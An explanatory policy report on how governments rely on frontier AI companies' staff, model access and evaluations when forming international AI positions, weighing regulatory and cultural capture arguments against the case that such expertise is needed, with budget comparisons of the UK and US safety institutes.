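# Government dependence on frontier AI companies' expertise in forming international AI positions

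## What governments take from frontier developers, and what capture means

Governments have negotiated over advanced artificial intelligence since the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose models and are known as frontier developers. They employ a large share of the people who understand how such models behave, and they decide who may examine a model before its release. A government weighing a treaty on dangerous models therefore gets part of its knowledge from the companies that the treaty would bind. Expertise dependence is a government's reliance on companies for the staff, access or evidence it needs to form a judgement.

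### Who forms a national position

A national position is what a government proposes, accepts or refuses in talks with other governments. Several offices usually help form it. The president's or prime minister's office decides the major questions, the foreign ministry conducts the talks, and the treasury and commerce ministry argue for growth, investment and exports. AI offices and safety institutes provide technical advice. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks, usually without power to regulate. A negotiator may see a test result only as a paragraph in a briefing written by someone else.

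In 2026, Britain's technical staff moved closer to the centre of government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, the prime minister gave the Cabinet Office, the department that serves him and his ministers collectively, responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute. He also created an AI Taskforce alongside his own office. In September the government appointed Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer earlier that year, as its vice-chair and as security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

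American arrangements are looser. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its other leaders, who report to the president and his chief of staff. The American safety institute belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

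Three bodies come up again and again in arguments about dependence.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It tests models before and after release and briefs British and allied policymakers, but it cannot order developers to do anything. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

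Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, the administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By 12 October 2026, two weeks after Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still the same small office, and this report uses CAISI for both periods.

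The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. EU officials can therefore require some of what British and American officials have to ask for.

CAISI's official tasks also include diplomacy. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists them on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. They include serving as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The British government gave its institute a different international purpose. It wrote in the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that a body of evidence on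 risk would lay the ground for "technically grounded international governance".

### People, access and test results

Governments take three things from frontier developers, of which people are the most visible. Few outside the companies have trained or tested a frontier model, so the institutes hire those who have. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making models behave as their makers intend.

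Not every outsider comes from a company, though. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who spent about nine months at the US institute, explains that he cost the government nothing because Stanford lent him. American law lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay for people who work as full government employees. The institute had reason to accept such help, since Congress had never funded it at that point and Reich described its money as the Commerce Department's "couch change".

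Governments also get access to developers' models. In pre-deployment testing, a developer voluntarily agrees to let government staff run their own tests on a model before its public release. In May 2026, CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a finished model refuses many harmful requests, and testers who see only refusals learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

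Companies have their own reasons to agree. Reich thought the bargain was easy to strike because a developer can say that it does not grade its own homework, and it may hope for some protection from liability if a disaster occurs. He also worried that the public would mistake a few narrow tests for a certificate of safety. He said the agreements set out how access would work and when the parties would share information about the tests. Since the companies sign voluntarily, they have a say in both.

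Finally, governments depend on developers for test results. A company-supplied evaluation is a test that the developer designed, ran or reported and that a government relies on. Unlike with access, officials read about the model instead of examining it. Reich criticized much of this material, saying that every company invents its own procedures, calls them red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and puts them on its website. The British government had made a milder version of this complaint in 2023, when it found "no common standard in quality or consistency" in developers' safety research.

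Governments also give developers information. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Governments without such an institute mostly have to rely on the developer's report or on what an ally shares.

### One piece of advice, from a test to a negotiator

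A hypothetical case shows how these dependences can combine. Shortly before releasing a model, a developer tests it on 50 exercises in breaking into computer networks. The model completes 12, or 24%. The developer's own policy treats cyber risk as serious once a model completes half, so the company reports a result well below that threshold.

A safety institute gets the model for ten days under a voluntary agreement. Its testers have no time to write new exercises, so they repeat 20 of the company's, and the model completes five, which matches the company's result. One tester, who helped write the exercises in her previous job at the company, tells her colleagues that completing half is a sensible threshold for serious capability. She is sincere and may be right. The institute then advises ministries that the model completes about a quarter of realistic intrusion exercises, below the level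 that experts consider serious.

An official at the foreign ministry has one page to brief the minister for a summit where other governments will propose binding limits on the release of models with strong hacking skills. He shortens the institute's paragraph to "current models do not yet pose a serious cyber risk". The treasury adds that limits could deter investment. The negotiator's instructions are to support the exchange of test results between governments and oppose binding limits for now.

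Nobody in this example lied or lobbied. The institute checked the measurement and found it sound, but it did not check the threshold, which the company had chosen. The threshold mattered more, because if it had been one fifth, the minister would have been told the opposite on the basis of the same 24% result. The company's choice reached the negotiator as the finding of the government's own experts. It may not have changed the negotiator's instructions, since the treasury's objection might have been enough to settle them, or the prime minister might have promised an ally months earlier to vote against limits.

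### Regulatory capture

People tend to call a case like this capture, but the word has a stricter meaning in the study of regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out to tighten the definition because they thought commentators alleged capture after every financial crisis or oil spill on very little evidence. They define regulatory capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests.

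- Capture can happen "in law or application". A legislature can write the industry's wishes into a statute, or an agency can bend a sound statute in applying it.
- The shift has to be consistent or repeated. A single ruling that pleases a company is not enough.
- It has to run away from the public interest, so anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between the repeated decisions of voters and the calculations of welfare economics as the measure.
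- The beneficiary is the regulated industry, but they treat this as shorthand. A trade union or another organised interest could capture a rule too.
- The industry must mean to cause the shift and must act to cause it. Industries also gain from officials' mistakes, from coincidence and from rules that serve everybody. Carpenter and Moss accept that this demand will miss some real cases, since they think false alarms far more common.

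Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls this test exceptionally demanding, mainly because the public interest is so hard to identify. He points to a footnote in which the editors concede that even their closest example, American airline regulation under the Civil Aeronautics Board, has not been fully proven.

Carpenter and Moss also hold that capture comes in degrees, which they measure against having no regulation. Suppose a well-made rule would bring the public a net benefit of £100 million a year. If industry influence cuts the benefit to £40 million, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If influence turns the benefit into a loss of £10 million, the capture is strong, and the public would gain from scrapping the rule or replacing it and its agency outright. The distinction depends on a rule's effects,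 so capture is weak even when an official thinks only of the industry's welfare, if the resulting rule still does some good.

Older theorists mostly thought of capture as companies obtaining regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced to save themselves costs. Corrosive capture seems more relevant to international talks on AI, since a government can help a company simply by declining to agree to anything.

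### From a rule to a negotiating position

All of this concerns regulation, but a diplomatic position may involve no regulator, rule or agreed public interest. Replacing "regulated industry" with "interested industry" is easy because Carpenter and Moss allow for other interests. Accounting for the other differences is harder.

Capture can be judged by comparing a government's position with the one that the same government, with the same aims, would have taken if its people and evidence had been equally good but independent of the companies. This is a better baseline than "no position", because refusing to sign is itself a position, whereas a rule can be compared with no rule. Weak capture would then mean a position that serves the country less well than the independent one, and strong capture a position so distorted that the country would have done better to stay away from the talks. Nobody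 can observe the independent position directly, so almost every case is open to argument.

Whether a government has been captured also depends on whose interest counts. A negotiator represents a national public, and a government may sincerely count its companies' sales as part of the national interest. NIST (2026) listed shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI among CAISI's focus areas. A British or Kenyan official who pursued that goal would need some other justification. Elections also matter. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency starts on its own. By the same reasoning, a president who campaigned against AI rules and then rejects a treaty has not been captured merely because the companies are pleased.

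One way around the problem is to judge a position against the government's declared aims. This is workable, but it will miss the companies' influence if officials absorbed the companies' outlook before they wrote the aims, because the position will then match the aims.

The definition of capture should keep intent, or the word will come to mean any influence. In the invented case, the company drew its line at half to guide its own releases, so this is dependence without capture. It would begin to look like capture if the company had picked that line at summit after summit to head off binding limits. The minister's page would be the same either way, and there have been few summits in which to look for a pattern.

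There are three main views on how dependence affects national positions. Some hold that it pulls positions toward those of the companies, largely through what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, which is influence through shared identity, status and relationships. Others hold that governments cannot form sound positions on advanced AI without the companies' people and access, even if relying on them risks bias. Still others think the worry is misplaced because political leaders set positions for their own reasons and technical staff have little influence.

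## The view that dependence pulls positions toward the companies

People who hold this view mostly accept that safety institute staff are honest. But they argue that officials who learn about AI from frontier developers, work beside the developers' former employees and measure danger with the developers' tests will gradually come to see the subject as the companies do. These officials will then in good faith recommend positions that suit the companies, and ministers will present the advice in negotiations as independent expertise. Gift rules and bans on holding shares would not catch this influence, because it involves neither gifts nor shares.

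The argument comes mainly from the study of banking. At a Federal Reserve conference in 2008, the economist Willem Buiter blamed part of the Fed's handling of the financial panic on "cognitive regulatory capture". He meant officials "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they oversee. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, explains in detail how this might happen. Rilinger's encyclopedia entry *Regulatory capture* (2026) distinguishes material capture, which works through bribery or the revolving door, from cognitive capture, which shapes what regulators notice and prioritize.

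### Why bank regulators agreed with banks

Kwak opens with a 1992 lawsuit in which a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business because of the favourable rules. Twenty-five states and several consumer groups supported Smiley, while the OCC sided with Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC and the bank won. In 2003, when the OCC proposed to override more state law, it received over 2,700 letters. Most that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the OCC changed some details and kept the core.

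Other agencies behaved similarly. The Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection law against certain lenders that belonged to banking groups, and all four banking agencies let banks hold less capital against complex securities. Kwak thinks many of these policies contributed to the crisis that began in 2007, but he finds it hard to show that officials worked against the public interest, given what anyone could have known at the time. Economists had plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was bad.

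Kwak therefore asks why officials so often found the industry's side of a contested argument more convincing. The question is also useful for AI, where experts disagree about how dangerous a capability must be before governments should restrict it. He argues that officials respond to identity, status and relationships as well as to argument and evidence.

### Identity

People favour members of their own group even when its members are strangers sorted at random or by some trivial attribute. In one psychology experiment of this kind that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, and were more willing to reward them and less willing to punish them. Another study found a similar effect among officers training with the Swiss army, who trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons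 at random.

Kwak points to the revolving door among bank regulators. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. He argues that regulators and lobbyists were much the same people at different points in their careers, so an official meeting a bank's representative met someone like herself. He sets aside whether any of them had done favours in the hope of a job. Officials' ideas about their own job mattered too. Before 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators to do that. Kwak tells of a bank executive who took a visitor for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. The visitor, who worked for the bank's regular supervisor, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

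The equivalent in a safety institute would be a tester who sees herself as one of the few hundred people doing serious safety research on frontier models, many of whom work for developers. She may accept it when a friend at a company tells her that a worrying result came from a badly written test, but want proof when a trade unionist tells her that the whole test missed the point.

Identity would probably work differently in a delegation, where the group that matters is the nation. A negotiator who spends a week facing foreign governments can easily start to count his country's developers as part of his own side and see a proposal to bind them as an attack on the country. This can happen even when the delegation includes no former company staff.

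### Status

In one experiment Kwak describes, researchers gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in fact more or less at random. The participants then played a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Players offered the stars more. People also copy those they look up to. When researchers let participants see one another's charitable gifts, low-status participants tended to follow high-status donors, and the reverse was less common. This influence is strongest on subjects that people find hard to learn about for themselves.

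Banks had several kinds of status. Regulators in Washington and New York saw how much bankers earned, and in 2005 a student newspaper reported that financial firms had hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Finance also had academic prestige. Kwak's best example is the statistical models that banks wanted to use to calculate how much capital they needed. An official who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule and a new theory. The old rule treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new theory had little practical testing, but famous economists supported it, and siding with it also felt more sophisticated.

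Frontier developers have money and prestige, and many of the best-known researchers in the field work for them. That status might lead staff at a safety institute to accept a company's threshold for dangerous capability because a celebrated scientist helped write it. A minister might repeat a chief executive's forecast in a summit speech because being associated with him looks modern.

Status is a difficult case for this view because people with high status often know more. Kwak allows that academic endorsement can be a fair sign that a theory is right. An official who defers to the leading expert on deceptive models may be using good judgement, and nobody can tell from the deference alone whether the official is responding to the expert's knowledge or status.

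### Relationships

People behave better toward those who can see them and whom they will meet again. In a trust game, participants cooperated less when their partners could not see what they had done. The researchers kept reshuffling the pairs, so players had little to gain from a good reputation and probably just cared what others thought of them. Kwak also cites a study of supermarket cashiers, in which a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who sat behind her and could watch her work, unless their shifts rarely overlapped with hers.

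Officials can be on good terms with consumer advocates as well as companies, but Kwak thinks relationships with officials favoured banks because the banks kept showing up. Campaigners were active in 2009 and 2010 while Congress debated financial reform, but once the agencies began writing the detailed rules, the industry had far more people to send to them. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, said it had held 475 meetings in five months, and that more than 90% were probably with large institutions or corporations.

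A safety institute that depends on voluntary access has a stronger reason to stay friendly than the OCC had, because the developer can decline to share its next model. Kwak's mechanism would work even without that threat. A tester who must talk to the same company engineers every month may soften a sentence in a report to keep the next call pleasant. Diplomats are in a similar position, because the big companies' policy staff can attend every summit and preparatory meeting, whereas a small charity may only be able to afford one trip.

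None of the experiments involved regulators, and the stakes were mostly small. They make the three influences plausible but reveal little about how far those influences would move an official who has to answer to colleagues and superiors and take account of published evidence.

### Complexity and the control of information

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter more as issues become more complex and agencies have less capacity to examine them. People who cannot assess an argument on its merits judge it by who is making it. Two other accounts explain more directly how an industry's knowledge gives it influence.

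The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture in a 2010 article in the *Duke Law Journal*. American agencies must consider every submission they receive when they write a rule. Interest groups can exploit this by sending masses of complicated material, and an agency with limited time ends up relying on shortcuts or on whoever can explain the material. Wagner's account applies less neatly to safety institutes, because no law makes them read everything a developer sends. But an institute that has a model for ten days and several hundred pages of the developer's own results is in a similar position, and it will probably begin with the questions the developer asked.

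Carpenter and Moss's book also includes a chapter on complexity and capacity by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. Kwak cites it for the point that an agency's ability to learn from a company's behaviour can depend on how similar their goals are.

For example, suppose a ministry must choose a delay of 0 to 100 days before a model's release. Only the developer knows how much delay the danger warrants, and the ministry considers every number equally likely.

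- If the developer always wants ten days fewer than the danger warrants, it can usefully tell the ministry whether the right number is above or below 70. On hearing "below", the ministry picks the middle of that range, 35 days, and on hearing "above" it picks 85. When the right number is 80, the developer wants 70. It prefers 85 to 35, so it tells the truth.
- If the developer wants 30 days fewer, then when the right number is 80 it wants 50. It now prefers 35 to 85, so it says "below". The ministry can work this out and has no reason to believe the answer. Moving the dividing line does not help, because once the gap reaches 25 days no message from the developer is worth believing.

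(The arithmetic follows a standard economic model of advice, not McCarty's own.) A government with no other source of knowledge therefore learns more as its aims come closer to the company's. This gives officials a respectable reason to move toward the companies. If they start from the company's idea of a reasonable delay, the company tells them more, but they then use that information to pursue the company's aims. Developers may volunteer less information to a government that announces before a summit that it wants binding limits. If that government had its own testers, it could form an estimate without asking the developers.

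### What Kwak does not claim

Kwak says that cultural capture is not necessarily capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. It meets their definition if an industry deliberately cultivates its regulators and this changes their idea of the public interest. The same influences also operate where the industry's position is a fair reading of the public interest. In those cases, "capture" describes a similar outcome but does not establish that anyone did wrong.

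Kwak also thinks that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. People always have several reasons for their beliefs, and an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook will have reasons for it that look sound. Kwak's own case, financial deregulation, has other obvious explanations. Academic finance seemed to support deregulation, think tanks and newspapers promoted it, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who favoured it before they reached Washington. Kwak says only that cultural capture probably contributed.

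This concession matters more for diplomacy than for banking, because more people shape a treaty position than an agency rule, and they leave fewer documents. Kwak still argues that this influence should not be ignored just because it is hard to test. An agency that guards only against bribery remains open to every other influence. He thinks this kind may last longer, because an official who has come to share a company's outlook does not know there is anything to reconsider, whereas one who helps it out of self-interest would accept a better offer from its opponents.

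Researchers have since tried to make the idea easier to test. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural Capture Among Regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten mechanisms. They define it as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour towards those of the regulated, "marginalizing alternative viewpoints". They reduce the mechanisms to five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. They also offer 33 behavioural indicators, which would let researchers observe what officials do instead of guessing at their motives.

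Their definition concerns officials' beliefs and conduct and does not require any policy to change. A safety institute could therefore be culturally captured while its government kept the negotiating position the prime minister had set. Showing that dependence moves national positions requires evidence both that it leads to the capture of officials and that their capture changes the government's position.

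### Studies of AI policy

The work closest to the subject of treaties is Li's (2023) *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, which develops a cultural account of capture from an ethnographic case study of the digital trade provisions in international trade agreements. The "third face" is the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that the deepest power lies in shaping what people take their own interests to be. The study suggests that a cultural account can apply to international agreements as well as domestic agencies, although trade officials have worked with industry for much longer than AI officials have.

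Research on industry influence over AI policy has mostly covered domestic lawmaking. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The 17 interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and were mainly about the United States. The experts were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Nobody the researchers approached worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered. The final list had 15 entries, and the table shows how many interviews some of them came up in.

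| Form of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem, the priorities or the measures | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies choose what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical or social standing | 7 |
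| Information overload | Companies send more than officials can assess | 1 |

The prominence of agenda-setting supports the view that dependence matters. Interviewees said companies promote default standards and ways of measuring harm, which governments then pick up. One thought companies like to argue over technical details, where they hold most of the data, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another said technical staff in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely. Wei and colleagues add that this moderation may sometimes be good.

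Other findings are evidence against the view. Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it had. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak found in finance. Identity had influence mostly along party lines or, in Europe, through appeals to national interest on behalf of local companies.

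The interviews are limited evidence because the sample was small, came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and left out current employees of the companies concerned. Giving people a list of influences also encourages them to recognise items on it. In early 2024, governments were only beginning to set up safety institutes, so there was hardly any group of AI officials who could have identified with the industry. The absence of Kwak's first mechanism at that time is therefore weak evidence about 2026.

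Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a more alarming conclusion and call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five articles came from Reuters and covered periods around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits. The Bletchley period also included negotiations over the EU AI Act. The other 25 articles came from the researchers' own collection. Two people coded each article separately and then resolved their differences.

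The paper is useful as a catalogue. It finds, for instance, that articles in which governments adopted the industry's framing often also contained an appeal to competitiveness. A minister at a summit may well use the same argument. But 249 instances of a "mechanism" do not amount to 249 instances of capture.

- Many of the mechanisms can occur without any official changing a policy. The two most common outside the field of public debate were companies disregarding existing laws and companies misinterpreting them.
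- The researchers had chosen the 25 articles from a set that was deliberately about regulation and the shaping of narratives. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those and in 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%.
- They kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained certain words, among them "openai", "google", "musk" and "ceo", which favours stories about companies.
- Before discussion, the two coders agreed exactly on 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. Discussion produced a final answer, but other coders might have arrived at a different one.

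Birhane and colleagues say themselves that their results cannot show whether any of these mechanisms caused a regulatory outcome.

In a third study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that senators took up three beliefs put forward by industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development cannot be stopped, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

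Her most telling example is a qualification that was lost between two hearings. At the first, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". This resembles what happened to the institute's advice on its way to the minister in the hypothetical case, but here it happened without the capture of any technical staff, because there were none in between.

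The third belief is directly relevant to national positions. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that security concerns had to be balanced against keeping the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that strengthened the Chinese system and wanted to promote AI that supported open societies. A senator who thinks this way has a reason to resist international limits that is unrelated to company profits, even if resisting them helps the companies.

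The senators may not have learned these beliefs from the witnesses. American politicians were praising innovation and worrying about China long before Altman testified. Some of the boldest claims also came from outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed a call to pause AI development, put the value of general AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach coded the testimony alone, so no second reader checked her themes. She also reports industry's share of the witnesses inconsistently. In the text she counts ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes only eight simply as technology industry.

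### Two opposite accusations

Critics who agree that companies are skewing AI policy disagree about the direction. At the first of those Senate hearings, Altman asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful models. Some people thought he was accepting regulation, while others thought an established company was seeking protection from competitors.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety practices, such as evaluating their own models, to avoid regulation by steering regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees similarly worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. If this is right, dependence should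 push governments toward negotiating positions that favour voluntary pledges, information exchange and tests that the developers help design.

The opposite view is that safety-minded companies want regulation because it will burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture. He said it was chiefly responsible for a wave of state legislation that was damaging start-ups. If so, dependence would push governments toward licences and strict international thresholds, which the largest companies could meet most easily.

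Both sides can use the theory that AI is prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf for the reasons: the technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The article warns that lawmakers trying to protect the public quickly may give the industry control of the rules. But the same conditions also make it easy for companies to talk a government out of having rules.

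The evidence on AI fits the first accusation somewhat better. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using policy against competitors. One of the three said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another thought that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because their products were not yet a successful business, a reason that has since become less convincing. The best-known state law that Anthropic endorsed, California's SB 53, also fits Sacks's charge poorly. It puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so it places little burden on small start-ups, although it could still burden a large rival.

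An interested party may be right, so its motives do not settle the argument. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly when companies and investors make them in their own interest. The same caution applies to venture capitalists who would profit from lighter rules and to developers who accuse one another. The two accusations can both be true of different companies, so a government could take in one company's support for thresholds through its safety institute and another's opposition to all rules through its commerce ministry. To work out which company's advice is sound, it would need people who can judge the technical claims without asking either company.

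### Why dependence may feed itself

The last part of the argument is that a government that needs expertise quickly can hire people who already have it, which makes training others less urgent. Suppose a safety institute has 40 testers who stay for two years on average, so it must replace 20 each year. If it trains five newcomers itself, it has to find 15 elsewhere. If a minister then cuts the training budget because recruits from the companies arrive ready to work, it has to find all 20 elsewhere. The institute cannot easily rely on former staff either, because their knowledge goes out of date within a few model releases.

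Universities might supply the experts governments lack, but several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought industry influence was strong there too. Academic researchers often lack the computing power to study large models without a company's help. One interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were outside the industry, and for that reason expected people to move between government and companies.

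The loop also affects what officials know to ask for. Staff who learned to test models at a developer will tend to write later tests, job descriptions and access agreements in the terms they know. After a few rounds, a ministry may no longer have anyone who would think of measuring the risk differently, and the companies' approach will look like the only professional one. By then the ministry might sincerely report that it didn't need outside views.

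But the loop doesn't have to continue. People hired from companies can train their colleagues and write down what they know, and an institute that pays for this will need the companies less each year. The argument is much weaker against governments that hire from the companies to build their own capacity than against those that treat hiring as a substitute for it.

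## The view that governments need the companies' people and access

A government that distrusts frontier AI developers has fewer other sources of expertise than a bank regulator who distrusts the banks. The regulator can turn to economists, accountants and her own examiners, but the AI companies have most of the experts in their field and all of the models. Defenders of expertise dependence conclude that a government that refused the companies' staff and access would still depend on them, and would know less than the governments it negotiates with.

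Suppose a summit is considering a rule that developers must submit any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for testing. Negotiators need to know whether a smaller model could be just as dangerous, whether a developer could stay under the limit by splitting up the training, and how long a useful test takes. If nobody on their side can tell them, they will probably accept the answer of whichever delegation sounds most confident, and that delegation may have got its answer from its own country's companies.

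Reich describes the same problem in domestic law. A legislature can easily require AI-generated material to carry a digital watermark, but it cannot write the technical standard. He thinks such a law would be "functionally inert" unless lawmakers worked on it with experts in the field. A treaty clause that requires governments to "test dangerous models" also lacks a technical standard.

Reiss (2014), a legal scholar, argues generally for closeness between regulators and industry, and objects to calling it "capture" because the word condemns the relationship in advance and hides its benefits. Industry usually has information that nobody else has, and it has more reason to share it with a friendly regulator. In the earlier example of the developer and the release delay, a ministry learned more as its aims came closer to the company's. Critics see that as a trap for officials, while Reiss sees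 a benefit that studies of capture tend to leave out.

Keeping company engineers out of government would not leave political leaders with neutral advisers. When Trump returned to office, his senior AI advisers were Sacks and another venture capitalist, Sriram Krishnan. ABC News points out that their expertise was in technology investment, not in evaluating models.

People who dislike heavy regulation make this case too. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a March 2025 newsletter essay, called the Biden administration's idea of AI safety "hopelessly broad". It still argued that the federal government should be able to judge for itself whether a frontier model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and that the institute doing this work should get more money.

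### Money and staff

Published comparisons of the British and American institutes' budgets differ. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. In July, Transformer wrote that UK AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI.

The figures differ mainly because CAISI borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology, and spread the loan over two years. Transformer therefore counted $15 million for 2026. UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, and Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* calls the institute the world's best-funded agency of its kind. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million, that budget is worth about $89 million.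 This is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million, so the Associated Press either rounded generously or started from a slightly lower British figure.

The gap may widen, because the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million in its October 2026 budget. Reports of the announcement do not give the period the money covers. If the government spread it over four years on top of the present budget, UK AISI would have about £96 million a year, roughly 13 times CAISI's allocation.

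Congress is moving more slowly. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would provide $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer reports another obstacle, a House rule that bars such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million.

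Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees, so CAISI probably has about 30.

Government pay makes it hard to hire more experts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily make more money in the private sector. FedScoop's account of his testimony gives no salary figures, but if an experienced tester cost a company $750,000 a year, matching that for 20 people would use up CAISI's entire $15 million and leave nothing for computing power. Kratsios wants people to come for "tours of duty". That would bring in current knowledge, but the testers would usually be thinking about their next job.

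Companies have started to fill part of the gap. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support UK AISI's £27 million Alignment Project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Britain's October budget included £165 million for a new programme on AI and biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports. That is more than the public contribution, but the companies set the price of their own credits, so providing them may cost much less.

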